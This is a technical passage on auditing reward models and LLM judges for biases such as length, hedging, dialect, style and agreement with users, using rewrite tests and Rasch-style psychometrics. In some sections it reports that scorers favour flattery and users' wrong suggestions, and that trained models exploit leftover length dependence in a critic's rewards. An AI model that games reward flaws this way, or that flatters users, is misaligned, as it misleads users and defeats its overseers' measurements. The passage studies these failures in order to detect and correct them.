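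One review started with a vowel, had typos in about 30% of its words, and received a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the spelling without being asked, which raised the reward to −5.6. Rewriting that version to start with a vowel again left the reward at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −2.0 for starting with a vowel, while comparing the two rewrites gives 0. As the researchers added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

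In a second test, they used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and measured the effect of length, which should be close to zero. They selected reviews so that the share of long reviews rose in steps from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and fell from 50% to 0% among negative ones. As this correlation between length and sentiment grew, the naive estimate changed sharply, the single-rewrite estimate stayed small but became steadily more negative, and the double-rewrite estimate hardly moved.

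### Smaller length effects in open reward models

Reber and colleagues then compared the naive and double-rewrite estimates for several high-scoring open reward models. With two rewrites, the effect of length was much smaller and the effects of complexity and helpfulness also shrank, but the effect of positive sentiment grew. They suggest that the length bias people report in reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons.

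NCSOFT's reward model was an attempt to fix several biases in FsfairX, including length bias. The double-rewrite estimates suggest that it improved less on length than it first appeared to, and that it may have begun to penalise complexity.

Some shrinkage is unsurprising because the naive difference includes real differences in quality. A comparison with estimates matched on quality would show how much of the remaining shrinkage came from other features. The rewrites may also have changed length by less than the difference between natural long and short responses. In the solid-state drive example, the final "short" version still explained a point that the original had only listed. An auditor should count the words in both rewrites and report the effect per unit of length.

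The method also has practical problems. When a response was a question, GPT-4o sometimes answered it instead of rewriting it. When asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, it produced phrases such as "annoyingly the same size". No automatic check guarantees a good rewrite, so someone has to read a sample. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice costs only about $60.

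### Concise and verbose answers to mathematics problems

Fein and colleagues tested for length bias by varying the length of correct answers. For each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, they used Llama 3.1 8B to produce a concise correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a verbose version of the correct answer. These averaged 171, 184 and 477 words, respectively. They then measured how often each of five reward models scored each correct version above the incorrect answer. If length made no difference, the rate would be the same for concise and verbose answers.

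| Reward model | Concise correct answer preferred | Verbose correct answer preferred | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The DeBERTa model, released in 2023, could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length, so it succeeded with verbose answers because of their length. The four newer models penalised verbosity. Fein and colleagues think the developers of these newer models overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses.

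The AllenAI model has the largest penalty, yet its rewards rise with length on RewardBench 2 (rank correlation 0.37). This may be because long responses in the benchmark are better or contain other features the model rewards, while the verbose mathematics answers add words to a solution that was already complete. The model may also treat mathematics differently from other subjects. Either way, the sign of a correlation does not reliably predict how the reward will change when someone lengthens a response.

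This test made the correct answer verbose with a single rewrite and left the incorrect answer unchanged, so side effects of rewriting could account for part of each difference in score. The rewriting instructions also asked for more explanation and context, which some readers would value. Rewriting the verbose answers to be short again and scoring the results would separate the effect of length from the effect of rewriting.

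### Uncertainty, position and agreement with the user

To test the uncertainty cue, the researchers used a template instead of a rewriter, replacing "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and leaving the rest of the answer unchanged. They accept that a reward model may prefer a direct correct answer to a hedged one, as long as it still scores the hedged correct answer above an incorrect one.

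On four sets of questions, hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9.4 points for DeBERTa and between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the other four models. Most models also preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version in only 0.7% of cases. On one dataset, PlausibleQA, however, the AllenAI model preferred the hedged version in 62.6% of cases.

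The position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question also affected accuracy. The standard deviation across the four positions ranged from 0.8 to 27.7 points, depending on the model and dataset.

To test whether reward models favor agreement with the user, the researchers added a suggested answer to the question. They kept only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the rate at which the models preferred it ranged from 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa).

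### Familiar writing styles

Fein and colleagues also asked whether reward models favour text that resembles the output of particular language models. They did not use rewrites for this. They took 4,800 responses to 2,400 prompts and calculated how predictable each response was to each of ten language models:

Δs = (log-probability per byte under model m) − (median of the same figure under the other nine)

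A high value means that the response is unusually typical of model m. The researchers then correlated Δs with the reward.

All five reward models tended to give higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with rank correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. For text typical of Llama 2 7B, Skywork-Llama-8B tended to give lower rewards (−0.21) and DeBERTa higher ones (+0.16). The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, so style typically accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward ranks.

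The paper describes the rewards as contaminated by style, but the evidence for this is weaker than for length or hedging because quality was not held constant. Text that resembles a stronger model's output may simply be better. An auditor could test for style bias by having several language models paraphrase the same response and comparing the rewards.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

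Fein and colleagues tried to correct these biases inside the reward models. For length, they took the model's internal state at the end of each verbose answer and each concise one, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction p. They then removed that direction from the internal state h of every new response:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p

Here α is the strength of the correction, normally 1. If a linear layer with weights w turns the state h into a reward, the correction subtracts α(p·h)(w·p) from the reward. It therefore changes the reward only when h and w both have a component along p.

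| Bias | Result of removing the direction |
|---|---|
| Length | The gap between concise and verbose answers narrowed in all five models. AllenAI's fell from 25.0 to 6.4 points. |
| Uncertainty | The accuracy drop fell from an average of 22.6 points to nearly zero. |
| Position | Results were mixed. DeBERTa improved greatly, but Skywork-Llama-8B did not improve on multiple-choice questions. |
| Agreement with the user | Harmful agreement could not be reduced without reducing useful agreement or causing other problems. |
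| Model style | The researchers argue that a single direction cannot work, because style is entangled with content. |

The correction for agreement had a severe trade-off because it also reduced useful agreement. On a set of BigBench tasks, it reduced Skywork-Qwen-8B's preference for wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, its preference for correct suggestions fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal states had trouble telling the two kinds of agreement apart, which helps explain why the correction reduced both.

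The length correction had little effect on general accuracy, with the average on RewardBench 2 falling from 70.1% to 69.3%. In best-of-n selection with 64 answers to each of 807 new mathematics questions, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, almost entirely because DeBERTa improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. These tests do not rule out that the correction moved the bias to another feature.

After the correction, the AllenAI model scored the verbose correct answer above the incorrect one 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%. But its correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 rose from 0.37 to 0.44, so an auditor could have wrongly concluded from the correlation alone that the length bias had worsened.

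### Translating responses into another dialect

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, and White Mainstream English, the variety usually treated as standard. Some of these reward models are language models trained directly on preferences, and their scores are calculated from the probabilities they assign to a response.

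One study used grammar and spelling rules to translate 1,843 preference pairs from RewardBench, including the prompts and both responses, into African American Language. All 17 reward models were less accurate on the translated pairs. Accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

A fixed penalty for the dialect can't explain this drop. Both responses in a translated pair have the dialect, so the penalty cancels. In the earlier regression for a continuous reward, the difference between the two responses is

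r₁ − r₂ = (b + g)(q₁ − q₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

where, as before, b is the reward per unit of quality, g is how much the cue changes it, and e is the residual. Accuracy falls if g is negative, which is non-uniform DIF, or if the dialect makes the remaining errors larger. Some of the human preferences may also have changed in translation, although Mire and colleagues assume that they did not.

To look for a fixed penalty on African American Language, the researchers compared the scores of the same response in that dialect and in White Mainstream English. All 17 models scored the White Mainstream English version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, even when the prompt was in African American Language.

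The result was much less clear for 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets. Six models scored White Mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts had no prompts, unlike the texts a reward model normally scores.

The direction of translation may also explain part of the disagreement. In the RewardBench pairs, the White Mainstream English version was the original, and a program translated it into African American Language. In the human-written pairs, the African American Language version was the original, and a person rewrote it in White Mainstream English. A reward model that gives awkward rewriting lower scores would favour White Mainstream English in the first set and African American Language in the second. People who had checked the spelling rules rated the translations 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning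 but only 3.01 for naturalness. Translating the RewardBench responses back, as in the double-rewrite method, would show how much of the preference comes from the translation process.

### Changing the dialect of the question

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer fixed. Ten reward models scored the correct answers to 1,200 reasoning problems, with each problem written in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English. Eight models gave significantly higher average scores with one dialect, but they did not all favor the same one. Yang reports that, for every model, the favored dialect changed between tasks.

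| Task | Average reward with Standard American English minus average with African American Vernacular English |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

These averages combine all ten models, whose scores have different scales. The standardised effects were small, at no more than 0.25 standard deviations.

Yang concludes that the models' dialect preferences are unstable. But the two versions of a question are different prompts, so the score differences may be only prompt offsets, which shift the scores of all answers to a prompt equally and so do not affect best-of-n selection. To find a bias that affects selection, an auditor should score at least two answers to each version of the question and check whether the gap between the answers' scores differs between versions.

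Yang also scored single words and word fragments as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Those found only in the dialect texts scored higher on average than those found only in the standard texts, which counts against the idea that reward models simply penalise dialect vocabulary. But the two sets also differ in meaning (the dialect set includes "wanna" and "lil", the standard set "calculate" and "regardless"), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dialect.

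### When the rewrite changes quality

Many cues are hard to change without changing quality. A longer answer has to contain something extra, and the addition may be useful. If the rewrite changes quality by Δq, the difference in reward is

d + b·Δq

Suppose a reward model scores the longer version of a response 0.5 higher, people rate it 0.4 points higher, and each rating point corresponds to 0.8 of reward. Quality then explains 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 of the difference, leaving 0.18 as the effect of length. If the raters also give unearned credit for length, the true effect is larger than 0.18. An auditor should report both the full 0.5 difference and the 0.18 that people's ratings do not explain.

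*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) combined double rewrites with human judgments. It tested four reward models and three LLM judges on responses rewritten to be longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. For each cue, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided which response was better.

The human judgments make the scorers' preference for lists look less like a bias. The scorers preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but people usually preferred it too, so the reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of these pairs. The scorers preferred the longer version less often, in 60.1% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with people more than half the time on technical language and vagueness.

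How often a scorer disagrees with people depends partly on how consistent people are. If people chose between two versions at random, any scorer would disagree with them about half the time. Comparing how often people and the scorer each prefer the version with the cue avoids this problem. The LLM judges preferred the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50% and the reward models' rate was similar to the human one. With 100 pairs, a human rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so small differences between people and scorers are weak evidence of bias.

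Vagueness is a special case because it usually makes an answer worse. A fair reward model should score the vague version lower, so an effect of zero would be a sign of a problem.

### Comparing the matched test with the rewrite test

A matched test uses natural responses but cannot control for every feature that accompanies the cue. A rewrite test controls for most of them but uses artificial responses. When an auditor runs both, the combination can narrow down the cause:

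| Matched test | Rewrite test | Possible explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Similar effect | The reward model responds to the cue itself | Have people compare the rewritten pairs, in case quality changed |
| Effect | Little or no effect | Another feature accompanies the cue; errors in the quality ratings; rewrites that barely changed the cue | Measure the cue in the rewrites, then rewrite the other features |
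| Little or no effect | Effect | Raters who share the preference; another feature that offsets the cue; rewrites that changed quality | Have people compare the rewritten pairs |
| Effect | Opposite effect | The cue takes a different form in natural responses and in rewrites | Read examples of both |

The two tests should cover the same prompts and the same range of quality, because the effect of a cue can vary with either. The auditor should compare the sizes of the effects, not just whether each is significant. Suppose the matched test gives 0.40 logits with a standard error of 0.10, and the rewrite test gives 0.15 with a standard error of 0.08. Only the first is significant, but if the estimates are independent, the difference of 0.25 has a standard error of √(0.10² + 0.08²) = 0.13, which is weak evidence that the two effects differ. When both tests use the same prompts, the estimates may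 not be independent, so the auditor should estimate the standard error of the difference by resampling whole prompts and recalculating both estimates each time.

An effect that appears only in the matched test can still matter. If a reward model gives a bonus for lists and long responses usually contain them, best-of-n selection will favour long responses even though length itself has no effect. A length penalty would be the wrong remedy, because it would also lower the scores of long responses without lists.

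If an effect appears only in the rewrite test, the human raters may share the bias, since matching on their ratings would hide a shared bias. The auditor then can't use the same raters to confirm that quality stayed the same, because they would rate the version with the cue higher. For questions with verifiable answers, such as the mathematics problems, checking correctness is safer.

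## Where the methods' assumptions fail for learned scorers

Psychometricians built their rater models for people who are slightly inconsistent, make errors independently of one another and mark a fixed set of scripts. Reward models differ on all three points. Like people, they can also mix several kinds of quality in one score, and their biases can change with the topic. Some of these violated assumptions distort an audit's results without triggering the usual warning signs.

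### Scores without random error

The Rasch model treats every rating as partly random. If a response has a 70% chance of a yes, a rater who marked it ten times without remembering earlier attempts would give about seven yeses. A reward model would give the same score all ten times. LLM judges fall between the two. In Sunkavalli's audit, repetition accounted for 7.8% of the variation.

Because a reward model gives the same response the same score every time, the standard error reflects only the choice of responses. For a human rater, it also reflects the rater's inconsistency. Scoring 100 responses ten times each with a reward model adds no information, but software that treats the scores as 1,000 separate ratings will report a standard error about a third of the correct size. Resampling whole prompts avoids this mistake.

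Fit statistics can mislead more seriously. Suppose human ratings place a set of responses evenly between −3 and 3 logits of quality, and half the responses at every level use markdown. A fair reward model with a cut at 0 passes every response above the cut and fails every response below it. The Rasch model predicts that 38% of responses at 0.5 will fail, but here none do. The residuals are smaller than expected, so the infit is 0.42, below the usual range of 0.5 to 1.5.

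A biased reward model has a lower cut for markdown responses and a higher one for the rest. If the two cuts are equally far from 0, the infit changes as follows:

| Gap between the cuts, in logits | Infit | Verdict by the usual range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | Too predictable |
| 1 | 0.49 | Too predictable |
| 2 | 0.69 | Acceptable |
| 3 | 0.99 | Acceptable |
| 4 | 1.38 | Acceptable |

The fair reward model fails the fit check, while one with a 3-logit bias fits almost perfectly, because its errors due to markdown take the place of the random errors that the Rasch model predicts.

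*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) shows both effects in a language model that was answering survey questions, not scoring. The model answered 14 items as various personas, and the researchers placed its answers on a scale based on human ones. Twelve items had infits between 0.45 and 0.68, compared with 0.80 to 1.27 for people. The other two, both about malware, had infits of 1.46 and 1.78, which would normally suggest erratic answers. But when the researchers fixed only part of the scale to human values, these two items came out 1.8 logits harder than they were for people, and their infits fell to 0.73 and 1.08. The high infits in the first analysis therefore reflected a consistent difference between the model and people on malware, rather than noise.

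When the researchers fitted the scale to the language model's answers alone, the model's predictability spread the item difficulties further apart and no longer lowered the infit. A Rasch model fitted only to reward models' scores could stretch the scale in the same way, so an auditor should not compare logits from that fit with logits from a fit to human ratings.

An auditor can simulate a fair scorer with no random error and compare the reward model's infit with that scorer's infit instead of with 1. Regressing the residuals on cues suspected of biasing the scores is a more direct test. The auditor can also score several paraphrases of each response and use the variation in reward as a rough substitute for a rater's inconsistency.

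### Scorers that make the same mistakes

Psychometric models with several raters assume that the raters' errors are unrelated after accounting for quality and severity. Reward models often share base models and preference data, so their errors may be related. An appendix to *RewardBench 2* shows that reward models ranked responses from their own base model, or a close relative, slightly higher than other reward models did. This effect remained after the researchers separated the reward models by training data. Reward models trained on preference data from the Tulu project also favoured Tulu models' responses more than those trained on Skywork data did.

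If n scorers have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent scorers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the errors of the nine LLM judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2. Difficult items explain little of this. When the study shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, the correlation fell to 0.06. On preference pairs from RewardBench, the panel was worth 2.0 judges. The same measure was between 4.0 and 5.8 for human annotators on the study's three main datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the LLM judges.

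Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, more accurate models are more likely to give the same wrong answer.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives the closest estimate for scalar scores. It found that four scorers were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which implies an average error correlation of about 0.56. But it measured the errors against another learned scorer, and any mistake in that reference looks like a mistake shared by the whole panel. Suppose four scorers have independent errors with variance 1, and the reference has random errors with variance 0.5. The scorers' errors will then appear to correlate at 0.5/1.5 = 0.33, and the panel will appear to be worth two independent scorers instead of four. The estimate of 1.5 may therefore be too low.

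An analysis that ignores shared errors will understate the uncertainty in its estimates of response quality. With nine scorers whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 logit, it will give a standard error of 1/√9 = 0.33 for each response. If the panel is equivalent to only 2.2 independent scorers, the correct figure is 1/√2.2 = 0.67. Disagreement among the scorers does not reveal this problem because it reflects only the errors they do not share. Afrin and Shihab prove that the shared part cannot be calculated from the scores alone, a result that generalises the earlier example of four reward models with a length bonus.

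One proposed method uses two outside references whose errors are unrelated. The auditor calculates one scorer's errors against the first reference and another scorer's errors against the second, then takes the covariance, so the references' noise cancels out on average. This worked in simulations, but suitable references may be hard to find. Two learned references were tested, and they correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to disagree about which responses were better.

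More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not help much either. On 120 mathematics problems with 32 candidate answers each, none of five alternatives chose correct answers clearly more often than a plain average of five scorers. An auditor building a panel should therefore look for scorers trained from different base models on different preference data, and report both the actual and the effective number of scorers.

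### Several kinds of quality in one score

DIF tests assume that the matching variable covers everything the score is supposed to measure. *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective* (Ackerman and Ma, 2025) illustrates what happens when it does not, using a mathematics test with story problems written at a fourth-grade reading level. Some fourth graders cannot read that well, so their answers reflect both reading and mathematics, while fifth graders who can are tested mainly on mathematics.

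In their account, DIF arises only when a question depends on an unintended skill and people in the two groups with the same intended ability differ in that skill. If the groups read equally well or the question requires no reading, there is no DIF.

The same reasoning applies to a reward model that responds to two qualities:

r = b₁·q₁ + b₂·q₂

Suppose q₁ is accuracy, q₂ is completeness, and the auditor matches responses only on accuracy. If long responses are more complete than equally accurate short ones by an amount D₂, the test will report a length effect of b₂·D₂, although the formula contains no term for length. With b₂ = 0.8, the result depends on where the responses come from:

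| Language model that wrote the responses | D₂ | Apparent length effect |
|---|---|---|
| Uses extra words to cover extra steps | 0.5 | 0.40 logits |
| Uses extra words to repeat itself | 0 | 0 |

The reward model is identical in both rows. Ackerman and Ma build their simulations the same way, giving both groups the same questions and changing only the distribution of abilities. A DIF result therefore depends on the sample of responses as well as the reward model, and it may not hold for responses from another language model.

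The 0.40 logits count as bias only if completeness was not meant to affect the score. Length effects are hard to classify because the extra words in long responses are a mix of substance and padding, and the mix varies across responses.

The auditor can run the regression with accuracy alone, then add separate ratings for completeness and any other intended quality. If the length effect falls from 0.40 to 0.05, completeness explains most of it. Ackerman and Ma likewise find that matching on the full set of abilities reduces DIF.

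An effect that remains may come from length itself, from an unmeasured quality, or from the reward model treating long responses differently, for example by giving accuracy less weight when there is more text. The last possibility resembles another case that Ackerman and Ma describe, in which two groups have identical abilities but approach a problem differently.

### Biases that change with topic or wording

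The basic models also assume that effects are additive, so that a bias has the same size and direction on every type of prompt. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 logits for length on creative writing prompts and subtracts 0.5 on mathematics prompts. In an audit with equal numbers of each, a test for uniform DIF will estimate an effect of zero. With 70% creative writing, it will estimate 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2 logits, which is wrong for both types. The dialect preferences in Yang's study reversed between tasks in this way.

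The direction of length bias can also depend on whether the answer is correct. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained a language model using rewards from a critic, a learned model that gives each answer a single score. The critic's scores fell with length for both correct and incorrect answers. After a correction for length, the correlation between score and length was −0.26 among correct answers and +0.22 among incorrect ones. An audit that pooled the corrected scores from both groups could have found almost no length bias.

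The auditor can detect such reversals by estimating the cue's effect separately for each topic and testing whether the estimates differ by more than chance. If the effects are 0.5 and −0.5, each with a standard error of 0.1, the test statistic is (0.5/0.1)² + (−0.5/0.1)² = 50, far above the 3.84 needed for significance with two topics. With many topics, a mixed model can estimate both the average effect and its spread. If the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the bias is substantial on most topics.

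The October 2026 *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* relaxes several of these assumptions at once. In simplified notation, its equation is

ln[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = φ·(q − β − η − ε − τₖ − γₖ)

- φ is how sharply this rater distinguishes good responses from bad ones on this criterion.
- β is the rater's severity on this criterion.
- η is the rater's extra severity towards this particular response.
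- ε is how much harder than usual this criterion is for this response.
- τₖ and γₖ are the rater's and the criterion's thresholds for category k.

The variance of η measures how inconsistent a rater is from one response to the next. The dynamic version lets η depend on the quality of the previous response, because a human rater may mark an average essay harshly after an excellent one. It also lets φ change over a marking session as raters learn or tire.

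The researchers developed the model for human raters and applied it to smell tests and clinical assessments. A reward model scores each response separately, so it does not need the terms for order and fatigue, although an LLM judge that reads several responses in one conversation might. The η term is more relevant, but the auditor needs several scores per response to separate it from ordinary residual error. The rater model also assumes that η averages zero and varies randomly, apart from the order effect, so a reversal between topics would appear only as inconsistency. To explain the reversal, the auditor would need to add the cue and the topic to the model.

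Harmless changes in wording can also alter how a scorer works. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven LLM judges with four versions of the same scoring instructions. One was the original, and the others had typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. The judges ran at temperature 0 to minimise random variation. For each judge, the researchers fitted a graded response model, which gives the chance of a score of at least k:

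P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(q − βₖ)))

The quality q of a response is the same for all four versions, while each version has its own discrimination α and thresholds βₖ. The researchers then calculated two measures:

- **Prompt consistency.** They measured how much estimated quality varied among responses with the same score, and compared this figure across the four versions. Its standard deviation divided by its mean should be at most 0.10.
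- **Reliability.** This is the share of variation in estimated quality that does not come from estimation error. It should be at least 0.70.

For text, only 15 of the 98 combinations of judge and criterion met both standards. For images, none did, because every judge was too sensitive to the wording. GPT-4o rated the fluency of summaries consistently (0.06), but GPT-4o-mini did not (0.60).

The consistency figures are imprecise because each is based on only four versions. They can also fail to show a change in severity. If the typos made a judge lower every score by one point, responses that shared a score would still share one, and the figures would hardly change. An auditor should therefore compare the thresholds as well. Choi and colleagues interpret low reliability as a basic limitation of the judge, but their follow-up suggests the scale is partly responsible. For three criteria on chatbot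 conversations, replacing a 3-point scale with a 5-point one raised reliability from 0.57–0.87 to 0.90–0.95.

A standard reward model has no scoring instructions to reword, so the auditor can instead make small changes to the user's question. The auditor can then compare the gap between two responses' rewards across the versions of the question, as with a change of dialect.

### Responses that change during training

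An exam board can usually assume that next year's candidates will resemble this year's. A reward model changes the responses it will later have to score. Under the usual reinforcement learning objective, the ideal trained model produces each response with a probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^(r/β)

where β is now the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose 20% of the starting model's responses use markdown, and the reward model adds 0.6 logits for it regardless of anything else. With β = 1, training raises the share to 31%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 99%. A bias that affected a fifth of the audited responses then affects nearly all of them.

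Best-of-n selection has a similar effect because it favours responses that the reward model overrates. Errors that average zero over a random sample therefore average above zero among the selected responses. Afrin and Shihab show that, for errors with roughly normal tails and a standard deviation of σ, the selected response's reward exceeds its true quality by at most σ·√(2·ln n) on average, leaving aside the prompt's offset. If σ is 0.5 logits, the limit is 0.83 logits with 4 candidates and 1.44 with 64.

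Lamparth and colleagues compared an audit of pooled responses with one of the candidate sets that best-of-n selection chooses from. They corrected the scores of five reward models with a published method that subtracts the estimated effect of length. Over all responses to a set of open-ended prompts, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but among the 64 candidates for each prompt, it rose from 0.103 to 0.116. After the correction, four of the five models tended to prefer shorter candidates on these prompts, and all five preferred longer ones on mathematics problems. With the AllenAI model, the accuracy of the selected mathematics answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Part of this failure comes from pooling responses across prompts, and an audit that compared responses only within prompts would have caught that part.

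Their training experiment tests the effect of optimisation more directly. They trained a small Llama model with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token of length:

| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of responses, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
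| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |

The length penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate on trivia. Training without the penalty had barely changed confidence or accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty discouraged hedging, which reward models already score lower. They did not measure whether the reward model's bias toward confident answers had grown, so the cause is less certain than the change in behaviour. The estimate for trivia accuracy is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%.

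*Unlocking the Critic* tracked the effect of a critic's length bias during training at four strengths of correction. With no correction, the critic favoured short answers and the language model's answers became 35% shorter. As the correction was strengthened, the change in length went to −4%, then +13%, then +34% with the full correction. The language model exploited whatever dependence on length remained in the critic's scores, even though an answer's length did not make it more likely to be correct.

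Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no statistic from a fixed audit sample can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or makes the responses worse. This holds even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response. Their proof uses four starting models that have the same audit data but lead to different outcomes.

If the audit sample comes from the starting model, the auditor can estimate the effect of training by weighting each response by e^(r/β). With β = 1, a response with a reward of 2 counts 7.4 times as much as one with a reward of 0. With β = 0.1, it counts 485 million times as much, so a single response can determine the estimate. Reweighting therefore works only when training changes the model only slightly.

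For larger changes, the auditor has to repeat the audit on best-of-n winners and on responses collected during training. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two different starting models and tracking cues that the correction did not target, such as confidence and flattery. Matching becomes harder because few responses without the cue remain. If 990 of 1,000 responses use markdown, the standard error of the comparison is about five times as large as with an even split. Controlled rewrites can supply more responses without the cue.

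### When misfit is a finding

Sachdeva and Boudol, who support Rasch methods, answer some of these objections by arguing that poor fit is information about the items, the raters or the quality being measured. A strict model leaves an unexpected pattern visible for someone to investigate, whereas an ordinary regression would absorb it into an extra term.

This defence is good when the scale has an independent basis and the auditor can trace the misfit to a cause. The malware items meet both conditions, because people's answers had fixed the scale and the items fit better once the analysis allowed for a different difficulty.

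The defence is weaker for low infit, which a reward model can have simply because it contains no random error. It does not apply at all to failures that leave the fit unchanged, such as a length bonus that every scorer in a panel shares. A change in the responses during training also leaves the fit unchanged if the audit finished before training began.

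## Judging the size of a bias and correcting it

A cue can affect the reward and still need no correction. The effect may be too small to change which responses score highest, or users may want the qualities that come with the cue. Correcting one bias can also strengthen another or lower response quality.

### From an estimate to a consequence

Suppose the rewards of responses to a prompt are normally distributed, and a cue adds 0.3 standard deviations. Take one response with the cue and one without it, otherwise drawn from the same distribution. The difference between their rewards has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of √2, so the response with the cue wins with probability

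Φ(0.3/√2) = Φ(0.21) ≈ 58%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Best-of-n selection strengthens the effect because the winner comes from the top of the distribution, where a small shift makes a larger proportional difference. If 8 of 16 candidates have the cue, the chance that one of them scores highest is

∫ 8·φ(x − 0.3)·Φ(x − 0.3)⁷·Φ(x)⁸ dx ≈ 64%

where φ is the normal density. The integral covers every score x that a response with the cue could get while the other fifteen candidates score lower. The table gives the chance that the winner has the cue when half the candidates do.

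| Bonus, in standard deviations | 2 candidates | 16 candidates | 64 candidates | 256 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 55% | 56% | 57% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 64% | 67% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 66% | 76% | 81% | 85% |

To use the table, an auditor divides the estimated effect by the standard deviation of rewards within a prompt. A bonus of 0.6 logits belongs in the middle row if that standard deviation is 2 logits, and in the bottom row if it is 1.

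A biased reward can change style much more than it lowers quality. If the rest of the reward measures quality perfectly, a bonus of 0.3 for the cue lowers the average quality of the best of 16 responses by only about 0.02 standard deviations, because it changes the winner only when the top candidates are close in quality. Reinforcement learning can have a larger effect, since the language model can learn to add the cue to nearly every response.

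When samples are large, statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of a bias or its effect on which responses win. With 20,000 independent responses with the cue and 20,000 without, the standard error of the difference is √(2/20,000) = 0.01 standard deviations, so a bonus of 0.02 standard deviations is significant at the 5% level. But a response with the cue would win only 50.6% of pairs against one without it, and would rank first among 16 candidates 51% of the time if half of them had the cue.

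An auditor should decide in advance what size of effect would matter and compare the confidence interval with that limit. If the limit is 0.1, an interval from 0.00 to 0.04 needs no action, one from 0.05 to 0.25 means more data are needed, and one from 0.2 to 0.4 shows an effect large enough to matter. The ETS size classes are based on a similar rule with fixed boundaries.

### Deciding whether a preference is unwanted

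The auditor then has to ask whether the cue is part of the quality the reward model is meant to measure, and whether users want it on this kind of prompt.

Lamparth and colleagues formalize the first question. They call a feature spurious if the expected true quality of a response does not depend on it once the prompt and the other listed features are fixed. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on which others are listed. In the parking-fine example, length is spurious if completeness is on the list, but relevant if it isn't, because longer responses tend to cover more steps.

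The second question matters because the same feature can help on one prompt and get in the way on another:

| Part of the intended quality? | Wanted on this prompt? | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Worked steps in a mathematics lesson | Keep the preference |
| Yes | No | Worked steps when the user asks only for the final number | Correct it for such prompts |
| No | Yes | Praise for a weak essay whose author enjoys praise | Follow the written standard, not the votes |
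| No | No | Markdown symbols in a plain-text email | Correct it |

The third row is the hardest because human votes can reward things a developer does not want. According to research that Lamparth and colleagues review, agreement with a user's beliefs is among the best predictors of human preference, and people notice fewer factual errors in assertive answers.

Ignoring the second question can lead to more errors. In a study by Bu and colleagues, cited in the same review, two methods of suppressing length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. Bu and colleagues' own method learns how much weight to give length on each prompt. An LLM judge preferred answers from the language model trained with this method in 37% of comparisons and answers from uncorrected training in 28%, with the rest tied. The method also produced shorter answers on average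 (228 tokens against 261).

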